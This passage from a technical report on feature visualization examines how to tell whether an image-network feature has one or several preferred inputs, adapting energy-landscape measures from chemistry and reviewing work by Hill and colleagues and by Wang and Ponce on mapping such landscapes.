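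Basin-hopping provides a version that needs less computation, because each hop already links one peak to another. *Visualizing Multimodality in Combinatorial Search Landscapes* (Sánchez-Díaz and Mengshoel, 2025) describes networks of this kind, in which the nodes are local optima and the links are moves between them. The monotonic version removes every link that leads to a worse optimum. Building these networks doesn't require finding the passes between peaks, but the links depend on the step size of the hops.

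### Relative prominence

The prominence of B is 6.0, but whether this is large depends on the scale of the activations. One option is to compare how far the two funnels' best peaks rise above the pass between them:

(h_B − P)/(h_A − P) = (9 − 3)/(10 − 3) = 0.86

For the 38-atom cluster, the ratio of the two barriers is 3.54/4.22 = 0.84, so the two landscapes are alike in this respect. For C, which joins A at 6.0, the ratio is only 0.25.

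A ratio close to 1 shows that the peaks rise to similar heights above the pass, but the pass may still be high. For example, two bumps that rise 0.10 and 0.12 above a plateau have a ratio of 0.83. It therefore helps to also divide the prominence by the height of the best peak above the activation of an ordinary photograph. If the median photograph gives an activation of 0, this second ratio is 6.0/10 = 0.6 for B and 0.1 for C.

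### Funnel weights

Neither ratio takes the width of a funnel into account. Chemists do this with the superposition approach, which treats the landscape as a collection of separate wells and adds up their contributions. Near peak i, the landscape is approximately

h(x) ≈ hᵢ − ½ Σ μⱼyⱼ²

where yⱼ is the distance from the peak in direction j and μⱼ is how strongly h curves downwards in that direction. If each input has a weight of exp(h/T), where T plays the part of temperature, the total weight around the peak is

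wᵢ = exp(hᵢ/T) · Π √(2πT/μⱼ)

The exponential rewards height, and the product over all directions rewards width. The weight of a funnel is the sum over its peaks.

With T = 1 and equal widths, the exponentials are 22,026 for A, 8,103 for B, 1,097 for C and 665 for D. The A funnel has 23,123 of the total 31,891, or about 73% of the weight. If the B funnel is ten times wider, the A funnel's share falls to about 21%, so the highest peak need not be the feature's dominant preference.

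This happens in the 38-atom cluster as the temperature rises. In *Structural relaxation in atomic clusters*, Miller, Doye and Wales calculated the weight of each funnel from a sum of this kind. The octahedral funnel dominates only at very low temperatures, because the icosahedral funnel has more and wider minima. Doye and colleagues estimate that the two are equally likely at kT = 0.118ε, about two thirds of the melting temperature. Miller and colleagues trust their sums only below kT = 0.2ε, because at higher temperatures the cluster spends much of its time in high-energy minima missing from their list. For a feature, a large T would similarly give much weight to low peaks that the search may have missed.

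The weights also give an effective number of funnels. If W₁, W₂ and so on are the funnels' shares, this number is

N = exp(−Σ W log W)

The exponential of the Shannon entropy of the funnels' shares equals 2 for two equal funnels and 1 when one funnel has all the weight. For shares of 73% and 27%, it is 1.8. *Effects of random pinning on the potential energy landscape* proposes the entropy itself as a measure of how many distinct states a glass can occupy.

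Width is hard to measure for images because the product has one factor for each of an image's 150,528 pixel values. If h curves just 0.003% more strongly around A than around B in every direction, the B peak is ten times wider. With a 1% difference, it is about 10³²⁵ times wider, and height hardly matters. With a generator whose code has 256 numbers, a 1% difference makes the B peak only 3.6 times wider.

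The formula is even less suitable for a ReLU feature with the penalty ‖x‖²/(2s²). Within each piece, h curves by 1/s² in every direction, so the formula gives all peaks inside pieces the same width, although their real widths depend on where the pieces end. At T = 1, a typical point on one of these hills would be 388s from the top, almost certainly in another piece. Random sampling avoids the approximation, but the samples must cross between funnels often enough for each funnel to get its correct share.

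### Frustration

Physicists call a landscape frustrated when it has competing good states with high barriers between them. De Souza, Stevenson and colleagues (2017), in *Defining and quantifying frustration in the energy landscape*, tested several measures on clusters, peptides and glasses, and found the following index the most useful. With the sign reversed for peaks, it is

F(T) = Σ [pᵢ/(1 − p_A)] · (h_A − Pᵢ)/(h_A − hᵢ)

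The sum runs over every peak except the highest, A. The share of the weight at peak i is pᵢ, and Pᵢ is the height of the best pass from i to A. Dividing by 1 − p_A makes the shares of the remaining peaks add up to 1. Without this division, the index would fall at low temperatures because A has nearly all the weight, even though escape from the other peaks is hardest there.

In the example, the last fraction is (10 − 3)/(10 − 9) = 7 for B, 4/3 for C and 2 for D. With T = 1 and equal widths, B has 82% of the weight outside A, and the index is 6.0.

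De Souza and colleagues found the lowest index values for the clusters of 13 and 55 atoms, which have one funnel each. The clusters with two funnels scored higher, and tightly packed soft spheres scored highest, at over 100. The researchers consider only differences of about a factor of ten important. Raising the C–D pass from 3.0 to 6.0 would halve B's prominence but lower the index only from 6.0 to 3.5, so the index is too coarse to settle a case like this one.

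The article is also inconsistent. It assigns values below 1 to clusters that easily find their best structure, but the printed formula can't produce such values because the pass is never higher than peak i. Measuring the numerator from peak i instead of from A would lower every value by 1, which would fit the text. Anyone comparing values should check which version was used.

A ridge causes a more serious problem. Two neighbouring peaks at 10 and 9.99 with a pass at 9.9 give a fraction of 10, although the activation hardly falls between them. A feature that responds equally to every shade of pepper could therefore look highly frustrated. *Effects of random pinning on the potential energy landscape* prevents this with a version of the fraction that leaves out all the minima in the same group as the reference minimum and sets a lower limit on the denominator. With a lower limit of 1, the two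 peaks give a fraction of only 0.1.

Protein researchers use another measure, the ratio of the temperature at which a protein folds to the temperature at which it gets stuck. According to *Surveying biomolecular frustration at atomic resolution*, this ratio is proportional to a Z-score, the gap between the energy of the folded structure and the average for randomized structures, divided by their spread. A rough equivalent for a feature is

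Z = (h_A − mean of the other peaks)/(standard deviation of the other peaks)

This ratio is 2.5/1.32 = 1.9 for the four peaks. Without B, it would be 9.2. Calculating it is a quick first check because it requires neither a temperature nor any passes. However, a low value could come from a ridge as easily as from a second funnel.

### Height and distance

In a single funnel, peaks further from the best one should generally be lower. Researchers who study search problems call this pattern a "big valley", because they usually look for minima. Sánchez-Díaz and Mengshoel recommend plotting the height of each peak against its distance from the nearest global optimum. A strongly negative correlation r between height and distance suggests one funnel.

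The four-peak example gives no distances, so suppose C is 2 units from A, D is 5 and B is 6. The correlation is then +0.54, because the most distant peak is also the highest of the three. Three points are far too few for a real test, but they show how a second funnel can reverse the expected sign.

Miller and Wales made such a plot for both versions of their 46-bead chain, measuring distance along the shortest path to the best fold. In the original chain, which has no single funnel, distance and energy were almost unrelated. In the version without competing attractions, energy rose with distance. Its paths were also shorter, with at most 15 rearrangements instead of 24.

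For images, distance along a path of connected peaks, or a perceptual measure such as LPIPS, is better than pixel distance. Even with a better distance measure, the correlation can miss a small second funnel when hundreds of peaks belong to the first. Plotting all the points makes the second funnel easier to see, as a separate group of high, distant peaks.

### An illustrative decision procedure

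The following procedure illustrates one way to combine these measures. It is not an established standard, and its limits are only starting points. H is the height of the best peak above the median activation for ordinary photographs, minus any penalty. In the example, H is 10.

1. Run the whole search at least three times from independent starts. If the runs disagree about the best peaks, or if the estimated chance of finding a new group is above 5%, the result is "undecided".
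2. Keep the peaks that rise at least half of H above the median photograph.
3. Put two peaks in the same group if a known path between them never falls more than 10% of H below the lower peak. Merge groups that share a peak.
4. If there is more than one group, look for better paths with at least three methods or starting paths. Then find the prominence of the best peak in each group, except for the group with the highest peak. If every such prominence is at least 30% of H, the feature has several separate preferred inputs. If any is smaller, the result is "undecided".
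5. If there is only one group, compare its images with LPIPS. If some pair differs more than half as much as two unrelated photographs typically do, the group is a broad ridge. Otherwise, the feature has one dominant preferred input.

All four peaks pass step 2, assuming the runs agree. Step 3 joins C to A (a fall of 1.0) and D to B (a fall of 0.3). B has a prominence of 6.0, above the limit of 3, so the feature has two separate preferred inputs.

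| Outcome | Images that a faithful summary needs |
|---|---|
| one dominant preferred input | one, from the highest peak |
| several separate preferred inputs | one for each group, with the group's weight; two in the example |
| one broad ridge | a series along the ridge, perhaps five to nine, with neighbours that look alike |
| undecided | the best image from every group found, labelled as provisional, with the best known path between groups |

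If one of several groups is a ridge, that group needs its own series. If it is still unclear whether a feature has one funnel or several, no number of images is known to be enough.

Step 4 includes several path searches because finding a better path could overturn the conclusion that there are several groups. Finding a new peak could also overturn the conclusion that there is only one.

The verdict also depends on the two limits. If both were half as large, C would no longer join A, but its prominence of 1.0 would be too small to count as separate, so the verdict would be "undecided". If both were twice as large, the verdict would still be two preferred inputs, although B would only just qualify. Reporting all three results would show readers how much the verdict depends on the limits.

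### The problem of temperature

The main objection to funnel weights is that a feature has no temperature, so someone has to choose T, and that choice can determine which funnel appears dominant.

| T | A funnel's share, equal widths | A funnel's share, B funnel ten times wider |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 98% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 42% |
| 1 | 73% | 21% |
| 2 | 61% | 14% |
| 5 | 54% | 11% |

One reply is to report the weights over the whole range of T, as in this table. If the funnels are equally wide, A has more than half the weight at every T, so the objection matters little. If B is ten times wider, the two have equal weight at T ≈ 1/ln 10 ≈ 0.43. A researcher could then say that A dominates only below this value, which is more informative than a share at one arbitrary T.

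Chemists have faced a similar problem. In *Energy Landscapes for Digital Alchemy*, Morgan and Glotzer (2019) treated two settings of a force law as extra coordinates alongside the positions of five particles. To calculate heat capacities, they had to give these settings a mass. This mass has no physical meaning, and they set it to 1. They warned against reading too much into the exact values of their frustration index, but their general observations held when they varied the mass.

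The landscape can also help identify which temperatures matter, because a peak in the heat capacity shows where the weight moves from one set of minima to another. In the 38-atom cluster, Miller and colleagues found a small peak at kT ≈ 0.12ε, where the weight moves to the icosahedral funnel, and a larger one at 0.18ε, where the cluster melts. Ballard and colleagues calculated the same quantity for the training loss of neural networks, which, like a feature's response, has no physical temperature. For a feature, such a peak would show the temperature at which the answer changes, but not whether to choose a temperature above or below it.

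Another reply is to replace the exponential weights with counts of natural images. This means collecting photographs that already activate the feature strongly, climbing from each in small steps, and recording which funnel each climb reaches. Suppose 1,000 photographs have an activation above 5, and 850 of them lead to the B funnel. B is then the more common preference on natural images, although A is higher. This method also gives no weight to peaks that no photograph leads to, such as those that Geirhos and colleagues created with silent filters.

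The counts depend on the collection of photographs and on the cut-off. With no penalty and a cut-off of 9.5, every qualifying photograph must lead to the A funnel, because nothing in the B funnel exceeds 9. A high cut-off therefore has the same effect as a low T. The cut-off is an arbitrary choice, as T is, but it is easier to understand, and researchers can compare it with the activations that affect the network's output.

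The objection also does not apply to the number of groups in the decision procedure, because peaks, passes and prominences do not depend on T. T affects only how much importance to give each group.

### Controls

Before applying the procedure to an unknown feature, researchers should test it on features with a known answer. Let u and v be two images of length 1 with u·v = 0, and allow only inputs of length 1. Three simple features cover the main cases.

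| Feature | Correct result |
|---|---|
| 10 u·x | one peak, at u |
| 10 max(u·x, v·x) | two peaks, at u and v, with a barrier of 2.93 |
| 10 √((u·x)² + (v·x)²) | a ring of equally good inputs through u and v, with no barrier |

The barrier in the second row arises because every path from u to v must cross a point where u·x = v·x. The two dot products can be at most 1/√2 there, so the pass is at 7.07.

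If ordinary photographs give about 0, this barrier is 29% of H, just below the 30% limit in step 4, so the procedure would return "undecided" for a feature that has two peaks by design. A limit of 25% would give the right answer here. It is better to choose the limits using tests like this one than to pick round numbers.

A harder test combines two units from a real network, such as one for dogs and one for violins, by dividing each unit's activation by its highest known value and taking the larger result. The map should show at least two funnels. If it shows only one connected region, as the low-loss paths found by Vrabel and colleagues suggest it might in pixel space, then a single region for any other feature in that space is little evidence of whether the feature's preferences are related.

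Wu, Dicks and Wales (2023) tested funnels against a known answer in *Archetypal solution spaces for clustering gene expression datasets*. They mapped the cost function of k-means, whose coordinates are the positions of the cluster centres. This function has no physical temperature. Like a penalized ReLU feature, it consists of quadratic pieces that meet at creases, so they defined a transition state as the lowest point on a crease, provided that the cost falls on both sides of it.

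One of their datasets contains 248 leukaemia samples, which doctors sort into either two or six types. The landscape had one funnel with two clusters, two or more competing funnels with four or five, and one main funnel plus a small side funnel with six. The frustration index was lowest at two clusters and dropped sharply at six, while three standard methods for choosing the number of clusters gave no clear support for either number. This is encouraging, but Wu and colleagues tested this range of cluster numbers on only one dataset. The landscape also had a single funnel with three clusters, which matches neither medical classification, so a single funnel does not prove that the number is right.

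Mapping features in an untrained network shows how much of a map comes from the architecture and the search method. A researcher could map 100 features in a network with random weights, divide each second funnel's prominence by H, and compare the results with those for the trained network. If second funnels are just as prominent in the random network, the funnels in the trained network are not evidence of anything it learned.

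Repeated runs show whether the map depends on chance. Doye and colleagues tracked how often new minima entered the lowest 200. After the first 3,000 minima, the next 1,000 displaced only 6 of these, and another 2,000 displaced 7 more. De Souza and colleagues obtained very similar frustration indices for one model glass from a single path with about 3,600 minima and from a wider search with about 40,000. *Effects of random pinning on the potential energy landscape* describes some minima that had low energies and closely resembled the reference structure but had high barriers around them in the graph, probably because the search had missed a transition state. If two nearly identical images appear in different funnels of a feature's map, researchers should search again for a path between them.

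**Changing the penalty** tests whether the funnels come from the feature or from the researcher's choices. The procedure should give the same result with the penalty at half and at twice its original strength, and preferably with a second generator. In the two-piece example from the section on choosing a space, there were two peaks only when s² was between 0.5 and 2. At s² = 1, halving the penalty raises s² to 2 and doubling it lowers s² to 0.5. These are the limits of that range, where the second peak disappears.

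## A complete map of learned image energy functions

Hill and colleagues carried out most of the procedure on image networks. They collected minima, sorted them into groups, estimated the barriers between the groups and drew the trees. However, they had trained these networks as energy functions, so they mapped each network's single output rather than a hidden feature of a classifier. Training lowers the energy of real images, such as handwritten digits, and raises the energy of images that the model generates. A minimum of the trained function is an image that is more probable under the model than its neighbours.

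Hill and colleagues describe activation maximization as the same kind of search, since raising a unit's activation amounts to looking for a peak of a probability distribution. They add that earlier work found only a few optima and did not map their basins or the structure among them. In most of their experiments, a generator turns a code into an image and a second network assigns the image an energy. Nguyen and Dosovitskiy's team used nearly the same arrangement for activation maximization, except that Hill and colleagues trained the two networks together. Replacing the energy network with a hidden feature would therefore require few changes to the method.

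### Attraction-Diffusion

A trained image energy has far too many minima to list, so Hill and colleagues group them by metastability. A region is metastable if a random walk on the energy surface explores it quickly but takes a very long time to leave it. Even the quick part is too slow to simulate, so their method, Attraction-Diffusion, adds a pull towards a known minimum X*. The walk then follows the altered energy

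E(X)/T + a‖X − X*‖

Here T is the temperature, which controls how easily the walk climbs, and a is the strength of the pull. The pull is equally strong at every distance from X*. A penalty on the squared distance would pull harder from further away and so distort remote parts of the landscape more.

To test whether a new minimum Y belongs with X*, the method works as follows.

1. Start a random walk at Y.
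2. Take a small random step that favours low values of the altered energy.
3. If the image is now within a set distance of X*, stop and put the two minima in the same group.
4. If a set number of steps in a row have brought the walk no closer to X* than it had already come, stop and count the trial as a failure.
5. Repeat the test from X* towards Y. A success in either direction is enough.

As with any path, the highest energy on a successful walk is an upper bound on the barrier, but a failed walk doesn't prove that the barrier is high.

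To map a whole landscape, the program descends from many starting images and tests whether a walk can connect each new minimum to the lowest member of every known group. If several tests succeed, the minimum joins the group with the lowest estimated barrier. If none succeeds, it starts a new group. The program also occasionally tests the lowest members against each other and merges any groups that a walk can connect.

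In these experiments, one trial took about as long as one descent. With nine known groups and a trial in each direction, each new starting image needs one descent and 18 trials, which together take about as long as 19 descents. If each descent took 48 seconds, the time Zhou's team needed for one MACO picture, 100 starting images would take about 25 hours and 2,000 would take three weeks. The trials can run in parallel, and Hill and colleagues usually found the main groups within the first 100 starts.

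### Choosing the temperature and the pull

T must be low enough that the walk stays in its basin without the pull, but not so low that the walk freezes. The pull must be strong enough to carry the walk over small barriers but not large ones. Hill and colleagues suggest taking two minima that probably belong to different groups and disturbing each one slightly to get a close variant. One then adjusts T and a until walks succeed between each minimum and its variant but not between the two original minima.

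They measured the limits of this range for three minima of an energy function for digits. Starting with a strong pull, they ran 20 trials, reduced the pull by 3% if any succeeded, and repeated this until all 20 failed. Two of the minima merged under a pull that left the third separate. The barrier between these two was almost zero, although they were far apart in pixel space and the straight line between them crossed a clear barrier.

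The strength of the pull also determines how much detail a map shows. Two maps of the same energy function for ivy leaves, made with pulls of different strength, showed the same three strong basins but different amounts of structure inside them.

The formula shows that the result of a trial depends on how steep a climb is as well as how high, which is a weakness of this grouping rule. Suppose T = 1 and a = 0.5. If the energy rises by 3 over a distance of 10, its slope is 0.3, which is less than the pull, so the altered energy falls all the way and the walk crosses easily. If the energy rises by 1 over a distance of 1, the altered energy still rises by 0.5. Attraction-Diffusion could therefore merge two minima with a barrier of 3 between them and separate two with a barrier of 1.

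Hill and colleagues consider stability a better criterion than barrier height because a basin still influences a walk at energies well above the one at which it joins its neighbours. That is a good reason if the aim is to describe how a search behaves. But this report defines separate preferred inputs by how far the activation falls between them, so for a feature it would be safer to use the trials to find groups and the recorded barrier heights to decide whether the groups are separate.

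### A test on a spin glass

Before turning to images, Hill and colleagues tested the method on a spin glass, a model magnet with 100 elements that each take the value −1 or 1. Random couplings favour agreement between some pairs and disagreement between others. Reversing the sign of every element leaves the energy unchanged, so each minimum has a mirror image with the same energy.

For comparison, they used a version of the Wang–Landau algorithm, which discourages a walk from returning to basins and energy levels it has visited often. They ran it for 500 million iterations and kept the 500 lowest minima. Attraction-Diffusion found 58 groups in 5,000 iterations, but each of its iterations includes a descent and many trials, so the iteration counts are not directly comparable.

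The older method's list included the lowest minima of 44 of the 58 groups. The other 14 groups were stable, but their energies were too high for a list of the lowest 500. Branches joined in mostly the same order in the two trees, with small differences at higher energies. This is good evidence that the newer method finds the main structure of a difficult landscape. It did miss the mirror images of some groups it found. The missed groups were smaller structures inside stronger basins, close to the limit of stability at the chosen pull.

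Nearly every individual path from Attraction-Diffusion had a lower barrier than the corresponding path from the older method. But most of the joins in the older method's tree were slightly lower, because its 500 minima provided more intermediate stops between distant basins.

### Digits, ivy and cats

The first image map used the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, with about 500 training examples of each. The images were 16 by 16 pixels, so the space had 256 dimensions. After 500 preliminary searches, another 2,000 found no new group. The map had nine groups: one for 0, one for 3, two for 1, three for 2, and two that did not represent digits. The two groups for 1 differed in which way the digit tilted.

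The tree's branches did not always match the digit labels. The left-tilted 1 joined the 3 at a low energy, while the right-tilted 1 joined the 2s on a different branch. Many individual minima were badly distorted or did not look like digits. When a generator supplied the starting images for a slightly retrained energy function, all but one of the groups showed recognizable digits, even though the searches still moved through pixel space.

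For all ten digits, Hill and colleagues used images of 64 by 64 pixels and searched a generator's code space of only eight dimensions. Every digit had at least one well-separated branch, and minima that showed the same digit generally joined at low energies. In one comparison, Attraction-Diffusion found a lower-energy path between two digits than an elastic band did, because the band stayed close to its initial straight line.

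Another experiment tested whether the map separates images that people can tell apart. The training images were 1,000 patches of an ivy photograph at each of four scales, from close-ups of mostly one colour to views of many tiny leaves. The close-ups formed a few strong basins. The second scale, where individual leaves have distinct shapes, accounted for most of the groups. The two widest scales each formed a separate region with little internal structure, and people also find these patches hard to sort into kinds. The result fits the prediction, but it comes from one texture.

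The map of cat faces shows most clearly that stability and barrier height can lead to different conclusions. Its tree has one trunk with low barriers throughout, probably because one cat face can change smoothly into another. Attraction-Diffusion still sorted the faces into groups with consistent shapes and colours, and the largest group shown has 729 members. The decision procedure in the previous section would probably classify this landscape as one broad ridge.

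### Spots and stripes

The most informative experiment for mapping features used patches from two textures, one with spots and one with stripes. Hill and colleagues trained one energy network and one generator on these patches, then mapped the same energy function twice, once with walks that changed the 256 pixels and once with walks that changed the four numbers in the generator's code.

| | Pixel space | Code space |
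|---|---|---|
| Starting images | from the generator | from the generator |
| Images within a group | similar to each other | similar to each other, and more regular |
| Shape of the tree | a single trunk | two main branches, with other groups joining higher up |
| Spots and stripes | not separated | partly separated |

In the code-space tree, one main branch contained ten groups of stripes, and the other contained five groups of spots and one unusual striped image. The remaining groups, mostly spots, joined at higher energies.

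Hill and colleagues attribute the single trunk to accidental regions of low energy. Training corrects the energy function only at images close to the training data, so the energy can happen to be low elsewhere. Walks through pixel space use these regions as shortcuts between spots and stripes. The generator produces few of the images in these regions, so most of the shortcuts disappear in code space.

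The barriers might instead come from the generator itself. The caption to the code-space tree suggests this, since it attributes the richer structure to well-defined barriers between the generator's clear images. As explained earlier, restricting paths to generated images can raise the barrier between two images but never lower it. We would therefore expect more separation in code space whether the lost paths ran through meaningless images or through good ones that the generator could not make.

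Later work shows that generators can have very sharp internal boundaries. Lobashev, Guskov and colleagues (2025), in *Hessian Geometry of Latent Space in Generative Models*, generated 60,000 images from each of three flat slices through the code space of a Stable Diffusion text-to-image model. Near some boundaries, changing the code by about 10⁻⁵ switched the image between a mountain and a lion, and magnifying the boundary revealed similar patterns at ever smaller scales. They suggest this happens because the codes form one continuous cloud while natural images form separate groups, so the model has to stretch a thin strip of codes across each gap. A sharp boundary need not be an energy barrier, but if the images in the strip are poor blends, a map through the codes will show a barrier there, even if a good path exists through images the generator cannot produce.

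One way to test this explanation is to remove the accidental regions and map pixel space again. In *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*, Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues (2019) confirmed that earlier training methods produced energy functions with serious defects. Long random walks on these functions ended in oversaturated images with much lower energies than real photographs. After training with carefully chosen noise and longer walks, long random walks continued to produce realistic images. They then mapped an energy function for flower photographs directly in pixel space and found groups with recognizable content.

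*Divergence Triangle for Joint Training* (2018) describes another map over images, in this case handwritten digits. The groups for 1 and for 6 formed larger basins that contained no other digit. Related groups can therefore join in a meaningful order even when the paths are not restricted to a generator's images.

These results make the paper's explanation plausible, but neither study repeated the comparison of spots and stripes. Looking at the images along the low-energy pixel paths would test the explanation more directly. It would be right if the images were meaningless patterns, but if they were ordinary textures that the generator could not make, the generator would have caused the barriers.

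Accidental regions may be an even greater problem for a classifier's hidden features. Training an energy function at least raises the energy of some unrealistic images, whereas ordinary classifier training does nothing comparable. The low-loss paths that Vrabel and colleagues found are consistent with this concern.

### Diffusion models

Since 2025, related work has mostly used diffusion models, which produce much more realistic images and don't require training a new energy function for each map. A diffusion model learns the score, the direction in which an image becomes more probable. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) explains that the score can be treated as the downhill direction on a series of energy landscapes, one for each level of noise. At high noise the landscape has one broad basin, and separate minima appear as the noise decreases.

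This interpretation has a weakness, because a network trained to give directions may not give the exact slope of any energy function. If it does not, adding up the slopes along two paths between the same images can give two different height differences, but a tree needs one height for each image. In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) avoid this problem by training a network to output the energy itself. Their estimates did not depend on which particular images they used for training, which is encouraging for comparing energies between maps.

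Methods for finding paths have also improved. In *Probing the Geometry of Diffusion Models with the String Method*, Moreau, Ferre and colleagues (2026) adapted a technique from chemistry to a pretrained model for 256 by 256 pixel images. They placed 71 points between two photographs, moved them using the score, and repeatedly restored equal spacing. When they pulled the points strongly towards probable images, the path between two photographs of beavers passed through cartoon-like pictures, and the most probable image on it was almost a single colour. The model assigned these images far higher probability than real photographs.

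This is the mismatch described earlier between a distribution's peaks and its typical samples. A plain image is more probable than a detailed one, but there are vastly more detailed images. Adding noise to the path search accounted for this and gave realistic images between the endpoints. For two small proteins, which have far fewer coordinates, the lowest-energy paths were realistic without added noise.

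If a feature map uses a diffusion model's probability as its penalty, its peaks and passes may be cartoon images, even if the model generates excellent photographs. Moreau and colleagues connected pairs of images but did not build a tree of all the modes.

Other researchers have studied the basins of diffusion models. *The Geometry of Phase Transitions in Generative Dynamics via Projection Caustics* (Sakamoto and Sakamoto, 2026) presents a detector for the moments during generation when an image settles into one mode. *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Verma, Dileep and colleagues, 2026) tests an image's stability by adding some noise and removing it with the model, hundreds of times. Like Attraction-Diffusion, this test shows whether an image stays in its basin, but it needs no target.

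In a model trained on 4,096 small photographs of faces, only 0.1% of ordinary samples were near-copies of training images. After 500 cycles, more than 30% were. Ordinary sampling had almost entirely missed these basins, much as searches that start from noise can miss a feature's peaks.

Stable images were not always meaningful. In an early version of a model trained on CIFAR-10, 50.9% of the runs settled on images that matched no single training photograph, including stripes and nearly uniform colours. With more training, the share fell to 0.98%. Imperfect training may also explain the two stable groups in Hill and colleagues' first map that were not digits.

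The number of basins can also depend on the amount of training data. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) illustrates this with a diffusion model trained on points from a circle. With few points, each has its own basin, but with 1,000 the basins merge into one continuous valley around the circle. The tilt of a handwritten 1 also varies continuously, and Hill and colleagues had only about 500 examples of each digit. With more examples, their two groups for the digit 1 might have merged.

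## Response landscapes measured in visual neurons and network units

Hill and colleagues mapped the single output of networks trained as energy functions. The neuroscientists Binxu Wang and Carlos Ponce have measured the landscapes of neurons' firing rates in monkeys and of hidden units' activations in an image classifier, which are closer to the landscape of a feature. They have tested whether a unit's peaks are connected, but have not built a tree of peaks and passes. Other researchers found low-loss paths between images in pixel space, which seems to conflict with Wang and Ponce's results.

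### Peaks in the visual cortex

Wang and Ponce (2022) used a gradient-free search in *Tuning landscapes of the ventral stream* because nobody can compute the gradient of a neuron's firing rate. They recorded from areas at three stages of visual processing in the cortex of two monkeys: V1 (early), V4 (intermediate), and the inferotemporal cortex, or IT (late). Wang (2023) describes the procedure in *Charting the Landscape of Ventral Stream Neural Code on Generative Image Manifolds*.

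1. Show the monkey about 40 images from a texture generator, each for a tenth of a second.
2. Record the firing rate between 50 and 200 milliseconds after each image appears.
3. Give the firing rates and the images' codes to an evolutionary algorithm, which produces 40 new codes close to the most successful ones.
4. Repeat for about half an hour, until the firing rate stops rising.

The firing rate rose significantly in 79% of 91 experiments. To map the landscape around the final image, Wang and Ponce applied principal component analysis to all the codes from the search. The first three components define a sphere of codes, and the final image lies close to the first component. They showed the monkey 101 images from the half of the sphere around the final image, on a grid with 18° steps. The best of these images produced 229 spikes per second on average, compared with 145 for the best photograph.

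Most maps showed one smooth bump. To measure its width, Wang fitted the Kent function, the equivalent of a bell curve on a sphere. For a round bump, the response at an angle θ from the peak, as a share of the peak's height above the baseline, is

exp(κ(cos θ − 1))

A larger κ means a narrower bump.

| | V1 | V4 | IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average κ | 0.72 | 1.82 | 3.19 |
| Response remaining 90° from the peak, for this κ | 49% | 16% | 4% |
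| Generations needed for most of the rise | 12 | 21 | 29 |
| Rise in a search limited to 50 random dimensions, relative to the full search | 101% | 84% | 71% |

Reducing the search from 4,096 dimensions to 50 made no difference in V1, so images that strongly excite V1 neurons must be common among those the generator can make. Images that strongly excite IT neurons are rarer.

Wang reproduced all three trends in a simulated landscape with a single Gaussian peak by narrowing the peak and making the response depend on more dimensions. The trends are consistent with one peak per neuron but do not rule out additional peaks. Wang also notes that the search may not find the highest peak, and that the maps are only two-dimensional sections of a much larger space, where other directions might connect the peaks.

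Most recording sites picked up several neighbouring neurons at once. If such a site has two peaks, they could belong to two different neurons.

### Counting loops and lines

A level set consists of all inputs with the same activation, like the contour lines at one height on a hiking map. On a two-dimensional map, each level set is made up of closed loops and lines that end at the edge. Morse theory relates a function's shape to its critical points, which on such a map are peaks, passes and the bottoms of pits. Away from the edge, the number and arrangement of contours can change only at the heights of these points.

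Suppose a large map has peaks at heights 10 and 9, with a pass at 3 between them. The contour is one loop at levels between 10 and 9 and two loops between 9 and 3, which merge into one just below 3. Counting loops while lowering the level therefore gives the same peak and pass heights as a disconnectivity graph.

In their level-set study, Wang and Ponce smoothed each of 90 maps from V1, V4 and IT, drew contours at 21 evenly spaced levels between the map's minimum and maximum, and counted the loops and lines at each level. They also recorded the lowest level at which the contour was still a single loop, above which the map has the shape of a simple hill.

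This index fell from V1 to IT, with a rank correlation of −0.565 between index and cortical stage. IT maps more often had one sharp peak, while V1 maps more often had several peaks or a fragmented shape. The index also fell with depth, with a correlation of −0.589, in a ResNet-50 that was adversarially trained, meaning its training included images altered to fool the network.

The paper reports 38,012 units for this analysis, but the correlation has 9,502 degrees of freedom, which suggests about 9,500 units. The ten layers have 9,512 channels in total and the method takes one unit per channel, so the larger number may be a count of maps, with about four per unit.

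Wang and Ponce acknowledge that a loop can break up either because of a second peak or because it reaches the edge of the map. The width of a peak alone can therefore change the index. Suppose two maps each have a single round peak, centred 30° from the middle of the hemisphere. With the average κ for IT, the contour stays a closed loop down to 20% of the way from the minimum to the maximum. With the average κ for V1, it reaches the edge at 54%. On a scale from 1 to 21, the index would be 5 for the first map and 12 for the second. Noise may add to the difference between areas, since the V1 maps were less repeatable than the others, but it can't explain the trend in the network, whose units have no noise.

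Even a perfect count would describe only the section. The function f(x, y) = y − x² has a peak at x = 0 along the line y = 0, but this is not a peak of the whole landscape because the activation keeps rising in the y direction. A section can also make one ridge look like separate peaks, as the straight line through the centre of the ring-shaped landscape did.

A section is more informative when it contains a path. One IT site responded most to a reddish-pink round object. The contour at 80% of the maximum response formed a loop around this peak, and the images along it passed through all the hues but stayed roughly round. The site also responded to photographs of an orange, a green apple and brown toast. The contour is thus a path between colours along which the estimated response stays at 80% of the maximum. This kind of evidence was missing for the red and green peppers of Nguyen and colleagues.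 Most contours did not correspond to a change that people could easily name.

### Searching at a fixed activation

To go beyond sections, Wang and Ponce searched the generator's whole code space for images that give a hidden unit a chosen activation. They first found a peak image I* for the unit. For each activation level c, they then looked for a code z that minimizes

|f(G(z)) − c| + βD(G(z), I*)

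G is the generator and D is the LPIPS distance between the two images. The first term keeps the activation close to c. With β = −5, the second term rewards images that look as different as possible from I*, and with β = 5 it rewards similar ones.

A local search starts at the peak, and a global search at a random code. Wang and Ponce assumed that if a level set is connected, a gradient-based search within it can reach every part. Local and global searches should then get equally far from I*. If the level set has several pieces, the local search should stay in one of them, and the global search should find images farther away.

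They tested 60 units in each of six layers, at 11 levels, with five types of search and 40 repeats, for a total of 792,000 searches, or 2,200 per unit. If each search took 48 seconds, the time Zhou's team needed for a MACO picture, one unit would take about 29 hours. At the same speed, making 200 climbs to list peaks and connecting 20 of the peaks with 19 elastic bands would take about eight hours. Comparing only the furthest local and global searches at three levels would take 240 searches, or a little over three hours.

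The global searches reached more distant images in every layer. The ratio of global to local distance averaged 1.53 and 1.62 in two middle layers and was larger in higher layers. Wang and Ponce concluded that the landscapes generally have several peaks with no ridge between them, that those of middle-level units are better connected, and that those of high-level units are more isolated.

This is consistent with the simple maps from IT and the deeper layers, because those maps cover only the region around one peak. If peaks are narrow and far apart, the others will usually lie outside the map.

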